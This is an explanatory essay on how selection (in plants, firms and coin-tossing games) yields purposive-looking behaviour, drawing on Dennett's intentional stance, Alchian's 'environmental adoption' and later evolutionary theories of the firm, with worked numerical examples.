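# Environmental adoption: purposive-looking behaviour produced by selection, and when it justifies attributing goals

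## Selection, purpose and the intentional stance

Selection is a process in which some variants persist or leave more copies than others because of how they differ. It operates on organisms in Darwinian evolution, on firms in a market and on computer programs in training. Whatever survives selection tends to behave in ways that suit its conditions. This often produces purposive-looking behaviour, which an observer could describe as aimed at an outcome, whatever its cause. Some survivors did aim at the outcome, while others merely happened to suit their conditions. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian coined the term "environmental adoption" for survival that does not depend on trying. It is difficult to say when a good fit between behaviour and conditions justifies attributing a goal to the system.

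Selection requires variation, a difference in success that depends on the variation, and some way for the successful variants to last or multiply. It does not require any individual to change. Imagine a meadow of a hundred plants, half of which flower 4 centimetres above the ground and half at 12 centimetres, for an average of 8. Weekly mowing at a height of 6 centimetres kills forty of the taller plants. The average among the sixty survivors is about 5.3 centimetres, and most of the flowers are now below the blade, although no plant has lowered its flowers. If the survivors set seed and their offspring resemble them, the next generation will also tend to flower low.

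A neighbouring meadow could reach the same average in another way, with each plant regrowing a shorter stem after the mower cuts it. This is adapting, which means that a system adjusts its own behaviour to its conditions during its existence. The two meadows would look the same until the mower's blade was raised. The plants that adjust their own growth would then soon grow taller, while the first meadow would stay short until tall plants seeded themselves back in. The two processes can also combine. Earlier mowing may have favoured plants that regrow short, in which case the individual's ability to adapt is a product of selection among its ancestors.

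### Three claims about a goal

Saying that a system "has a goal" can make three different claims, and one can be true when another is false. The first is that the system's behaviour serves an outcome, meaning that it tends to bring the outcome about. The second is that an observer can predict the behaviour well by treating it as aimed at the outcome. A goal attributed only on this second ground, with no claim about what is inside the system, is an as-if goal. The third is that the system contains a represented goal, an internal state that stands for the outcome and steers behaviour towards it. In the first meadow, low flowers serve seed production. But an observer who thought the plants were trying to stay under the blade would expect them to lower their flowers when the blade drops to 3 centimetres, and they would not.

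The example of a thermostat distinguishes the claims further. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, shows how one might explain its behaviour in terms of belief and desire. It closed the boiler's switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. Now suppose that an electrician mistakenly connects the switch to a cooling unit. The switch stays closed as the room gets colder, so the device works against the outcome it used to serve. The description still predicts what the switch will do, provided the observer also attributes to the thermostat a false belief about what closing the switch achieves.

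It is harder to say whether the thermostat represents a goal. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work prompted Bennett's comments, points out in *True Believers* (1981) that the same control mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. He still grants it a minimal representation of the world. He then imagines enriching it with an eye that can spot shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do, and Dennett finds no point at which representation suddenly begins. Someone with a stricter standard will deny that a dial setting represents anything, but will still agree with Dennett about when the switch will move.

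### The three stances

Dennett's account of as-if goals starts from the fact that we can predict the same object in several ways, which *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) calls stances. From the physical stance, we use the object's physical state and the laws of nature to predict, for example, that a branch will break when the snow comes. From the design stance, we predict what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. In Dennett's later example, we can predict that an alarm clock will go off at the hour set on its dial without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, we need the physical stance to predict what it will do.

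An observer who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and so also assumes that its design is good, not just that its parts work. Dennett's example in 1971 was a chess-playing computer. Tracing the energy through the machine would in principle predict its next move, but would take a hopeless amount of work. Tracing the program would also predict the move, but Dennett thought that the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent can still predict the move by working out which one is best, given the rules and goals of chess and the information the machine has, which might include the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Rationality here means only optimal design relative to a goal and a set of constraints.

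The method seldom predicts a single move, but in a typical position it narrows very many legal moves to about half a dozen that a sensible player would consider. It can also fail when a flaw in the program produces a blunder that nobody could foresee by asking what a good player would do. Using the method does not commit the person playing the computer to a view about machine minds. On Dennett's account, the choice of stance is pragmatic, and the same person may take the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve it and the physical stance to repair it.

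Dennett later set out the procedure in steps. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and then which desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The observer credits the object with believing every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. In an example from the 1971 paper, a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on the left and cheese at the hole on the right. The observer credits it with beliefs about the cat and the cheese, but not about the number of floorboards, and with desires to eat and to avoid peril, and so predicts that it will go right.

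If the mouse goes left, the observer will probably question whether it saw the cat before questioning whether it is rational. This freedom to adjust the attributed beliefs is a danger, because with enough of it the intentional stance would fit anything. Dennett raised the problem himself, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. It should then stay put, and it does. Dennett's answer is that attributing this belief and desire gives the observer no new predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and someone then chose beliefs and desires to match.

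Another objection to that answer is that predictive power seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett develops this objection from a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street would need no talk of beliefs to predict human beings, just as an engineer needs none to understand a thermostat. Dennett replies that these Martians could predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but would fail to see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a person overhearing a wife on the telephone as she learns that her husband is bringing the boss to dinner and asks him to pick up wine. That person can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same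 prediction only by calculating what happens at every junction on the road.

Bennett uses a similar idea, which he calls the unity condition, to test when attributing goals is justified. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers just those cases. The description "it does what it thinks will get it food" unifies them. The lectern clearly fails this test, and a simple thermostat seems to fail it too, since one mechanism explains everything the thermostat does and describing it in terms of beliefs and desires unifies nothing further.

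### Fictions or facts

An attribution of goals might predict well and unify cases that nothing else unifies, yet still be only a convenient way of talking. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay from the early 1980s reprinted in his collected papers, Stephen Stich (2011) complains that Dennett will not settle this point. In some passages Dennett treats beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions" that help in calculating what someone will do. In others he promises to legitimise them, so that no discovery in brain science could easily show that people lack beliefs and are therefore not responsible agents. Stich also notes that Dennett calls beliefs abstract, calculation-bound entities and, three pages later in the same paper, says that the ordinary notion places them midway between such entities and concrete ones.

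Dennett's own papers give the complaint some support. His 1971 definition of an intentional system left open whether the system really has beliefs and desires, and required only that ascribing them explain and predict its behaviour. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. The later paper tries to reconcile the two sides by treating belief as an objective phenomenon that an observer can detect only by adopting a certain predictive strategy. In it, Dennett also admits that he had sometimes invited the more subjective reading.

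Stich has a sharper argument, based on a concession by Dennett. Replying to an earlier criticism by Stich, Dennett allowed that some discoveries would upset our view of people as believers and moral agents, such as finding that some of them are organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. But the puppets would behave as they always had, and the intentional stance would predict their behaviour as well as ever. If predictability were all there is to having beliefs, the discovery should not change our view of them as believers. Stich concludes that the notion of belief that matters for responsibility is more than a predictive convenience.

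Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gave the fullest answer to charges of this kind, though without naming Stich. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that physicists take seriously because they help to describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost is equally well defined but useless. For Dennett, an abstraction is good if it captures a pattern, and he then says exactly what makes a pattern real.

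Dennett uses six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, which gives five black bars, and then adds a different amount of random noise to each picture. The bars are almost perfect in the cleanest picture and invisible in the noisiest. Any such picture can be transmitted dot by dot in 900 bits, a verbatim listing called the bit map. The cleanest picture can be described in fewer bits by stating the rule for the bars and listing the few dots that break it. The noisiest has so many exceptions that the rule saves nothing. Dennett adopts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. A pattern is then real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever thinks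 of that description.

Standard information theory puts figures on the saving. If each dot breaks the rule with probability *p*, independently of the others, the corrections cost on average at least

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits per dot. With 1 per cent of the dots wrong, the corrections for a whole picture come to about 73 bits. With 25 per cent wrong they come to about 730, and with 50 per cent to the full 900. The short statement of the rule comes on top. So the bars remain real by this criterion even when one dot in four is wrong, but the saving then depends on a good code. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, and a plain list of exceptions, which is how Dennett words his example, therefore beats the bit map only up to about ninety of them. A picture with a quarter of its dots wrong has roughly 225.

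Often the observer does not care which dots are wrong. Two of Dennett's pictures differ in detail, but for many purposes both count as bars with 25 per cent noise. Somebody who bets on the next dot by following the rule and allows for that rate of error will make money. A rival who has found some order in the noise will make fewer mistakes but has to do more calculation for each bet, and may end up no richer. Dennett sees the same trade-off in everyday predictions of people's behaviour.

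He moves from dots to behaviour using the Game of Life, John Horton Conway's grid of cells that switch on and off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. These rules are the grid's entire physics, so an observer can predict every future state with certainty. In principle, one can build a machine inside the grid that runs any program, including one that plays chess. An observer who recognised the chess machine could predict its next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method can fail, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. But it takes far less computation, and this advantage remains even when the observer knows the underlying laws completely.

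This answers the suspicion that as-if goals are only fictions, because a story made up to suit the data, like the one about the lectern, gives no advantage in betting on what comes next. A drawback is that more than one pattern may be real. Dennett imagines two observers who interpret a woman called Ella differently and are both successful over the long run. One expects her to kill herself and the other does not. Dennett holds that even if she does, the second observer may be entitled to count the case as noise, and that no deeper fact need settle which interpretation gave her real beliefs. He ends the paper by declining to say whether his view is realism or instrumentalism. His argument does not settle the case of Stich's puppets. Their behaviour compresses exactly as well as a person's, so the discovery about Mars would not remove any pattern in what they do, whatever else it would take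 away from them.

### Selection and the source of the pattern

The puppets raise the question of what produces a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that the pattern in people's beliefs and desires must come from a matching pattern of sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett thinks this is possible but not required, and he made a second set of pictures to show why. These began as fuzzy clusters of black dots around five centres. A simple routine then repeatedly picked three vertically adjacent dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly crisp bars emerged, although no step in the routine drew an edge. Dennett thinks selection can work in a comparable way. It preserves regularities that amount to good design, but the creature need not contain a statement of them, just as a bird's wing does not contain the principles of aerodynamics. If he is right,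 successfully predicting a creature's behaviour by treating it as if it had a goal is weak evidence that it represents that goal.

Selection also gives an observer a reason to try the intentional stance. Dennett imagined landing on a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and react to events but otherwise resemble nothing on Earth. If natural selection has been at work there, the visitor can assume that the inhabitants respond to at least some common kinds of event in ways that favour survival and reproduction. The visitor finds out what endangers and sustains them, works out which goals and information would serve creatures with those needs, and attributes desires and beliefs accordingly. The reasoning is circular, as Dennett acknowledges, because the beliefs one attributes depend on the desires one assumes, and vice versa. Only the creatures' evident needs, the regularities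 in their behaviour and the assumption of good design constrain it.

Stich disputes that last assumption. Selection favours whatever is advantageous, and false beliefs are sometimes more advantageous than true ones. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then treats every similar food as poisonous will be wrong most of the time, but it may well outlive a more discriminating neighbour. Reliably reaching useful answers also doesn't amount to sound reasoning, since an invalid rule of thumb can work well enough in the environment where it arose. Dennett could define the rational response as whichever one selection favoured. Stich replies that observers would then have to study the creature's physiology, surroundings and history before predicting anything, when the appeal of the intentional stance was that it spared them this work.

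Dennett's argument survives in a narrower form, as his own phrase about the more common kinds of event suggests. Selection is a reason to expect behaviour that suits the conditions in which it took place. It is a much weaker reason to expect a sensible response to conditions the creature's ancestors never met. Among familiar foods, an observer who attributes to Stich's cautious animal the goal of staying alive will predict its behaviour well. But on an island where everything edible happens to resemble the meal that made it ill, the animal may starve surrounded by food that the observer expected it to eat.

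## Alchian's travellers and coin-tossers

In the 1940s economists were arguing about whether businesses behave as the textbooks describe. In the textbooks, a firm expands its output until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, because profit is highest at that point. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) traces the dispute to a 1939 article by Robert Hall and Charles Hitch, who reported that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb that starts from the full cost of production. Richard Lester later concluded that the textbook theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in its terms, while Fritz Machlup defended it by arguing that they do. Armen Alchian thought both positions irrelevant, because an economist can predict what firms do as a group without knowing how their owners reason.

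### Why "maximise profit" names no action

Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) starts from an argument by the economist Gerhard Tintner. When a firm cannot foresee the results of its actions, each action has a range of possible outcomes, and the ranges overlap. Suppose a cautious plan is equally likely to bring a profit of 40 or 80, and a bold plan is equally likely to bring a loss of 100 or a profit of 300. The bold plan has the higher average, 100 against 60, but it could ruin the firm. An owner told to pick the plan that earns the most cannot tell which one that is. The owner could follow that instruction only if every possible outcome of one plan beat every possible outcome of the other.

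Once the year is over, the owner can sensibly ask which plan would have earned the most. Alchian accepts "maximum profit" as a description of a result, but not as a rule for choosing. Maximising average profit is a rule that names an action, in this case the bold plan, but Alchian objects that the average ignores the spread of possible profits, and so ignores the uncertainty. He allows that an owner might rank whole spreads by preference, but economists were still looking for a criterion to rank them by. His conclusion is therefore narrower than his wording sometimes suggests. Firms can follow sensible rules under uncertainty, but no rule guarantees that they will choose the plan that turns out to earn the most.

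Alchian had already met this problem in his work for RAND, a research organisation that depended chiefly on money from the US Air Force. His first study there, as Levallois recounts, concerned the cost of building 22 types of aircraft from the Second World War. Contractors predicted the labour that each aircraft would need with equations of the form

log₁₀ *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *N*,

where *m* is the direct labour per pound of the *N*th aircraft. Engineers spoke of an "80 per cent curve", on which every doubling of output cuts the figure by a fifth, so that *b* is about −0.32. For a run of 1,000 aircraft, Alchian found that such predictions missed by 25 per cent on average. He concluded that planners could not choose reliably between two programmes unless the predicted costs differed by more than the likely error. The overlapping spreads of the 1950 paper put the same point in general terms.

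RAND's economists also lacked an agreed standard for comparing outcomes. In January 1950 RAND presented the Air Force with a large study that ranked bombing systems mainly by their cost for a given amount of damage. Air Force critics, nearly all former aircrew, objected that the study gave human lives no more weight than machinery. Alchian helped search for a better criterion. According to Levallois, this experience convinced him that more powerful maximisation techniques would not solve the problem.

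### The road with petrol

Owners may be unable to identify the most profitable action in advance, so Alchian explains which firms last by realised positive profit. Firms that earn more than they spend stay in business and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning lay behind their decisions. A firm has to do better than its actual competitors, not earn the most possible, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everybody loafs. "Even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," Alchian writes. An explanation of which firms survive can therefore leave out motives. To see how far such an explanation can go, he temporarily removes all reasoning and foresight from his model.

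Thousands of travellers set out from Chicago, each choosing a road at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only cars still moving are on that road. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict this with certainty, even though none of the drivers knew. Someone who saw only those cars might call their drivers wise or far-sighted, when they were lucky.

Now suppose the petrol moves to the seventh road. The cars stranded there fill up and drive on, while those on the third road run dry. The traffic shifts from one road to the other, as it would if the drivers had heard the news and crossed over, but no driver has changed course. An observer who assumes that all the drivers want petrol and know where it is will predict the new flow correctly, but will wrongly expect the drivers on the third road to turn off towards the seventh.

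Alchian writes that the survivors may appear to have adapted themselves to the environment when the environment has adopted them, and he draws the same contrast with plants on the sunny side of a building. "Adopted" is a metaphor, since nobody picks out the cars on the third road. The process still counts as selection, because being near petrol keeps those cars going, even though luck put them there. Alchian warns economists not to infer that individuals have changed just because the survivors change with their conditions. He calls this error economic "Lysenkoism", after the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who held that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

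The traffic can shift only because the travellers differed from the start and the stranded ones were still there. If a breakdown service had cleared the stranded cars, moving the petrol would have stopped all traffic until new travellers set out. Bankrupt firms are more like the cleared cars than the waiting ones. An industry that changes by selection alone therefore needs a supply of new firms that differ from the current survivors.

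### A million pairs of coin-tossers

Alchian uses an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that luck could explain why some firms last for generations. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. In each pair, the winner of the first toss takes the lead, and the pair plays until the scores are level again. Alchian reports that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

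Scores can be level only after an even number of tosses, which we can write as 2*n*. There are 2²ⁿ equally likely sequences of that length, and C(2*n*, *n*) of them give each player exactly *n* wins, where C(2*n*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* tosses out of 2*n*. Border (2021), in *Simple Random Walk*, proves that equally many sequences of that length never bring the players level at all. With two tosses, for instance, the players finish level in two of the four sequences (heads then tails, or tails then heads), and they are never level in the other two. With four tosses, both counts are six out of sixteen. The chance that a pair is still playing after 2*n* tosses is therefore

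C(2*n*, *n*) / 2²ⁿ ≈ 1/√(π*n*),

where the approximation comes from Stirling's formula for factorials and becomes more accurate as *n* grows. A year of 365 eight-hour days contains about 10.5 million tosses, so a million pairs dwindle as follows.

| Time played | Tosses | Pairs still playing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 2 | 500,000 |
| 1 day | 28,800 | 4,700 |
| 1 year | 10.5 million | 246 |
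| 10 years | 105 million | 78 |
| 100 years | 1.05 billion | 25 |
| 1,000 years | 10.5 billion | 8 |

Alchian's figures are somewhat higher, perhaps because they come from a rougher formula. Borel had worked on this problem during a long dispute with the biologist Félix Le Dantec, who denied that chance obeys any law or could drive evolution. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) explains that Borel estimated in 1914 that the scores would stay apart throughout a million tosses in about one game in 1,000. His estimate was one over the square root of the number of tosses, whereas the sharper formula gives about one in 1,250. The rougher formula would leave about 98 pairs after ten years and 10 after a thousand, closer to Alchian's figures. Alchian's argument works equally well with either set of figures.

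The surviving pairs would look remarkable to anyone who met them late in the game. After the first toss every leader is one win ahead, so the leads across all the pairs total a million. Because the coins are fair, this total stays the same on average, and pairs that have stopped contribute nothing to it. The leaders of the 78 pairs remaining after ten years therefore share a total lead of about a million, or nearly 13,000 wins each. A pair that has lasted ten years has a 71 per cent chance of lasting another ten, while a new pair's chance of lasting ten is about 1 in 13,000. Only their accumulated leads protect the old pairs, which have learned nothing, but an observer who saw old firms fail less often than new ones might credit them with learning. Even so, Border shows that every pair will eventually stop with probability one, although the average wait is infinite.

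Alchian concludes that we can't judge whether luck explains a firm's hundred years in business until we know how many firms started out. Of a million pairs of coin-tossers, 25 last a century by chance, so a few survivors would need no further explanation. If only a hundred pairs had started, the chance of even one lasting a century would be about 1 in 400, and a survivor would be good evidence that something besides luck was at work. We would also need to know the size, risk and frequency of each firm's commitments. If the pairs tossed once a month instead of once a second, about 23,000 of the million would still be playing after a hundred years. Alchian even suggests that the real economy may contain fewer old firms than luck alone would produce.

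Later writers who use the paper have not always been as cautious as Alchian. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, draw on him to argue that a firm's existence is some evidence of its relative efficiency. It may be, but the coin-tossing example shows that we cannot say how strong the evidence is without the missing numbers. The example also does not show that firms in fact survive by luck. No pair of coin-tossers starts with a trait that will help it last, so selection has nothing to act on, and a mathematician can predict how many pairs will remain but not which ones. In the travellers example, an economist who knows where the petrol is can predict exactly who will keep moving.

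### A wage rise to which no firm responds

Alchian applies the travellers' lesson to the question that had divided Lester and Machlup. Even if wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce, the textbook prediction that industry will use less labour per machine can still come true. Alchian gives no figures, but an example with two imaginary firms shows how. Firm A uses 10 workers and 5 machines, and firm B uses 5 workers and 10 machines. Each worker and each machine costs 10, so both firms spend 150. Both take in 165.

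| Firm | Workers | Machines | Profit at a wage of 10 | Profit at a wage of 11 | Profit at a wage of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

When the wage rises to 12, A spends 170, makes a loss and eventually closes. B spends 160 and survives. A had two workers for each machine and B had half a worker, so the average ratio of workers to machines falls from 1.25 to 0.5, although neither firm changed its methods. Alchian therefore held that questionnaires like those economists had used could not test the theory, because they recorded whether owners adjusted, and the theory could be right about the industry even if no owner did.

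Other changes in the wage would show whether the firms were adapting. Owners who adjusted to costs might start replacing workers at a wage of 11. If owners don't adjust, both firms still make a profit at that wage, and the average ratio stays at 1.25 unless B expands with its larger profit. Returning to the old wage would be a similar test to raising the mower's blade over the two meadows. With A gone, the ratio would stay at 0.5 until somebody founded another firm like A.

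Alchian's prediction concerns the population of firms, and it may not describe any one of them. Before the wage rise, for example, the average firm has 7.5 workers and 7.5 machines, but no such firm exists. He compares the economist to a physicist who predicts the behaviour of atoms without supposing that they know the laws of nature, and he says the resemblance to statistical mechanics is no coincidence. That branch of physics explains stable properties of a gas, such as temperature and pressure, by averaging over molecules whose individual movements nobody can follow.

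Levallois argues that this statistical way of thinking did more to shape the paper than its biological language suggests. Alchian had studied statistics under W. Allen Wallis, who taught him the methods of the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In 1953, after the economist Edith Penrose had attacked the use of biology in the theory of the firm, Alchian replied that his theory "stands independently of the biological analogy". He added that readers of an earlier draft had urged him to include the analogy. Levallois concedes that this reply may have been an easy way to avoid Penrose's criticism. A letter Alchian wrote to Milton Friedman in November 1949, before the paper appeared, is better evidence. In it, he described the paper as an attempt to bring the methods of both statistical mechanics and evolutionary biology into economics.

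The two influences are hard to separate, because Fisher had helped to found modern evolutionary theory and taught statistics through biological examples. Averaging explains how a population can be predictable when its members are not, but it doesn't explain why the average shifts towards fewer workers. That happens through selection, because firms that lose money leave the industry, whereas the molecules of a gas stay in their container however they move.

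### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian next puts purposive behaviour back into the model. Owners who cannot work out the best action tend to copy practices common to the successful firms around them, such as a customary markup or the usual accounting ratios. Much of what looks like unthinking convention may therefore be copied from what once worked for some firm. Owners can adapt this way without knowing why the practice they copy is profitable.

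Copying can also produce novelty by accident. A firm that imitates a competitor imperfectly may acquire a feature that suits the conditions better than the original, and others will then copy that feature. In Alchian's analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. Some innovators set out to do something new, but the process does not require that intention.

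A firm may instead proceed by trial and error. Alchian thinks this will lead it to the best available position only if the owner can tell whether each trial was an improvement and the route never passes through anything worse. He pictures a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can crawl to the top of its rock, but to reach the top of the mound it might have to climb down for a while or hop to another rock. Suppose a shop earns 30 at a price of 9, less at 8 or 10, and 45 at 13. An owner who makes small price changes and keeps those that increase earnings will settle at 9.

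Changing conditions make the search harder. If the owner raises the price in the same month that a competitor closes, a rise in profit does not show whether the new price was a good idea. Alchian concludes that in a changing environment the owner can tell only whether a result is tolerable, so trial and error becomes a matter of survival or death. What works then emerges because many firms try many things, and no single firm has to find it by searching. The shop's owner has a goal and responds to results, yet may never get beyond a mediocre one, while the drivers on the third road kept moving without knowing that it had petrol. Success or failure alone is therefore poor evidence of whether there was a goal.

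Alchian wrote that individual motivation and foresight are sufficient but not necessary for the results economists predict, and that he was not claiming they are absent. The foresight must be accurate to be sufficient, since on his own account careful owners can fail. He also noted that when the future is uncertain, people who judge from the best available evidence will still disagree, so their choices as a group may look random. The figures for firm B would be the same if its owner had bought machines because she expected wages to rise, so we cannot infer from them whether she foresaw anything.

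Alchian says that how common a practice becomes depends on the chance that somebody tries it as well as on its chance of surviving once tried. At a wage of 12, a firm that made the same product with 5 workers and 8 machines would earn 25, five times as much as B, but it can't affect the industry if nobody founds it. Alchian warns that an economist may be pushing his luck in expecting firms to converge on what perfect foresight would have chosen. Levallois reads him as making a bolder prediction, that given time an industry will consist only of firms that maximise profit.

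## Firms that survive without maximising profit

Milton Friedman made that bolder prediction in 1953. In a passage quoted by Manne and Zywicki, he wrote that under a wide range of circumstances firms behave "as if they were seeking rationally to maximize their expected returns". He did not believe that owners calculate which decisions would do this. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots we can predict by assuming that the player solves the equations for the best angles. No player does, but anyone who could not somehow get much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman argued that the owner of a firm that stays in business may likewise decide by habit or by chance, but that decisions consistent with maximisation bring in money for expansion, while other decisions lose money.

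Friedman treated maximum profit as an as-if goal and judged it only by whether it gave good predictions. He compared surveying businessmen about their reasoning to asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. His claim is still stronger than Alchian's, because he held that individual firms come close to the most profit they could make, while Alchian predicted only industry averages and required only that surviving firms make some profit. Firm B in the wage example survived while earning far less than it could have with fewer machines, which fits Alchian's theory but not Friedman's.

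Tokumaru, in *Innovation and Organization*, finds an intermediate step in Stephen Enke's work. Enke argued in 1951 that economists cannot predict what one firm will do in the short run, but that active competition will eventually leave only firms that have fully or almost fully optimised. This prediction depends on how hard firms compete and how long conditions stay the same.

Friedman also compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which grow as if each were seeking as much sunlight as possible. *A Tale of Two Classics* attributes the leaves' behaviour to genetic evolution, the billiard player's to hours of practice, and the firms' to the elimination of competitors. A player who moves to a slower table will hit the ball harder after a few misses, but a firm that has lasted only because its competitors failed has no comparable way of correcting itself when conditions change.

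### Methods that outlast a bad year

Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the use of biological analogies in economics in 1952. Firms have no genes, and Penrose argued that without motives we cannot assume that competition will eliminate all but the best adapted. Levallois reports in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that she thought any theory of the firm must include people's striving for profit, and that a biological analogy with no room for it should be dropped. In her view, calling an innovation a chance mutation left it unexplained, when one could simply say that somebody was trying to do something.

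Alchian's reply that his theory did not depend on the biology answers the complaint about analogy, but the theory still needs something to make firms' methods persist, as heredity makes traits persist. Closing firms changes an industry only if firms keep their methods for longer than it takes losses to ruin them. Suppose that firms A and B had drawn a new mixture of workers and machines at random every January. A high wage would close whichever firms had drawn too many workers that year, but the survivors would then draw again, and the industry would use as much labour as before.

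Sidney Winter built this requirement into a model in 1964. Tokumaru explains that Winter separated a firm's action, such as the price it charges today, from the rule that produces it. Rules persist, so they can provide the continuity that Penrose found missing. But profits depend on actions, and different rules can produce the same action.

A shop that always adds 20 per cent to its costs shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in price loses the shop 6 per cent of its sales. If each item costs *c* and the percentage of sales lost is *e*, the most profitable price is

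*c* × *e* / (*e* − 1),

which is 12 for an item that costs 10. The shop charges exactly this, as would a competitor that calculated the best price every morning. No amount of competition can separate them while conditions stay the same. If customers then become less sensitive, so that *e* falls to 3, the best price rises to 15. The competitor will raise its price and the shop will stay at 12.

In Winter's model, profitable firms expand and loss-making firms shrink until every remaining firm earns zero profit. Firms with different decision rules can then coexist if their rules lead to the same action at the prevailing price. A large change in conditions might remove firms that do not maximise profit, but only if the new conditions last long enough to ruin them. If conditions change too quickly, there may be no firm that consistently takes the best action. New firms with a poor rule may also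 enter the industry faster than losses can remove them.

The best action can also change as successful firms grow. If the few firms that happen to take the best action expand, they will buy more materials and push up their price, and that action may no longer be best at the new prices.

Nelson and Winter developed these ideas into a theory of the firm in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They described a firm by its routines, meaning the skills, conventions and procedures it uses repeatedly. Some govern daily production, some govern investment, and others govern how the firm revises its routines. In their best-known simulation, firms keep a technique while it earns an acceptable return. They search for a better one or copy a competitor's only when it does not. Managers therefore have aims and respond to results, but nobody has to maximise profit. The theory includes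 both heredity and deliberate change, so it addresses much of Penrose's criticism.

Firms that maximise profit can still come to dominate, as they did when Nelson and Winter assumed that prices were fixed and that every firm had the same technology. The maximisers won there because they had the most to reinvest. However, in a 1986 simulation by Ulrich Witt, which Tokumaru also describes, maximisers earned the most but were less likely to survive than firms that followed adaptive rules. The maximisers kept their scale so close to the ideal that they had little margin when demand changed unexpectedly.

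Routines also make it harder to tell what selection has favoured. Competition acts on the results of a whole business, and Winter pointed out in 1991 that an excellent solution to one problem can make up for blunders elsewhere. Competitors who copy a successful firm may copy the blunders as well. Philosophers of biology would say there was selection for the excellent solution, because it caused the success, but only selection of the blunders, which came along with it.

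### How a profit-maximising firm fails

Contrary to Friedman, Dutta and Radner (1999) prove in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* that, under certain assumptions, a firm that maximises profit will go bankrupt with probability one, while some firms that earn less have a chance of surviving for ever.

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a reserve of capital that grows or shrinks with its uncertain earnings. The owner decides how much to withdraw to pay investors and himself, and the firm fails when the reserve is empty. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected total of these withdrawals, with later ones discounted at the rate of interest. They cannot define it as earnings, because an owner who maximised expected earnings would never withdraw anything.

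A maximising owner therefore has to weigh a dollar in hand against a dollar in reserve. When the reserve is low, an extra dollar in it is valuable as insurance against bankruptcy, but this value falls as the reserve grows. At some level, which Dutta and Radner call *b**, an extra dollar in reserve is worth exactly one dollar to the owner. He withdraws only the excess above *b**, so the reserve can never grow beyond that level. Each time the reserve reaches *b**, there is some chance that a run of losses will empty it before it gets back, and over unlimited repetitions such a run is certain to occur.

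An owner who instead withdraws a constant amount can escape this. If the firm earns *m* a year on average, the owner withdraws *w*, the starting reserve is *y* and the variance of a year's earnings is *s*, the chance that the firm never fails is

1 − exp[−2(*m* − *w*)*y* / *s*]

when *m* is greater than *w*, and zero otherwise. The reserve then tends to grow, and the larger it is, the longer the run of losses that would be needed to empty it.

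The table below is for a hypothetical firm that earns an average of 10 a year, with a standard deviation of 20 (so *s* is 400), and starts with 50 in reserve. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, *b** is about 84. The last column gives what Dutta and Radner call profit.

| What the owner withdraws | Chance of never failing | Expected discounted withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 0 |
| 4 a year | 78% | 67 |
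| 6 a year | 63% | 91 |
| 8 a year | 39% | 106 |
| 10 a year | 0 | 109 |
| Everything above 84 | 0 | 164 |

The best policy is worth 164, far more than any other, but it is certain to bankrupt the firm. A cautious owner who takes 6 a year gives up almost half that value for a 63 per cent chance that the firm survives for ever.

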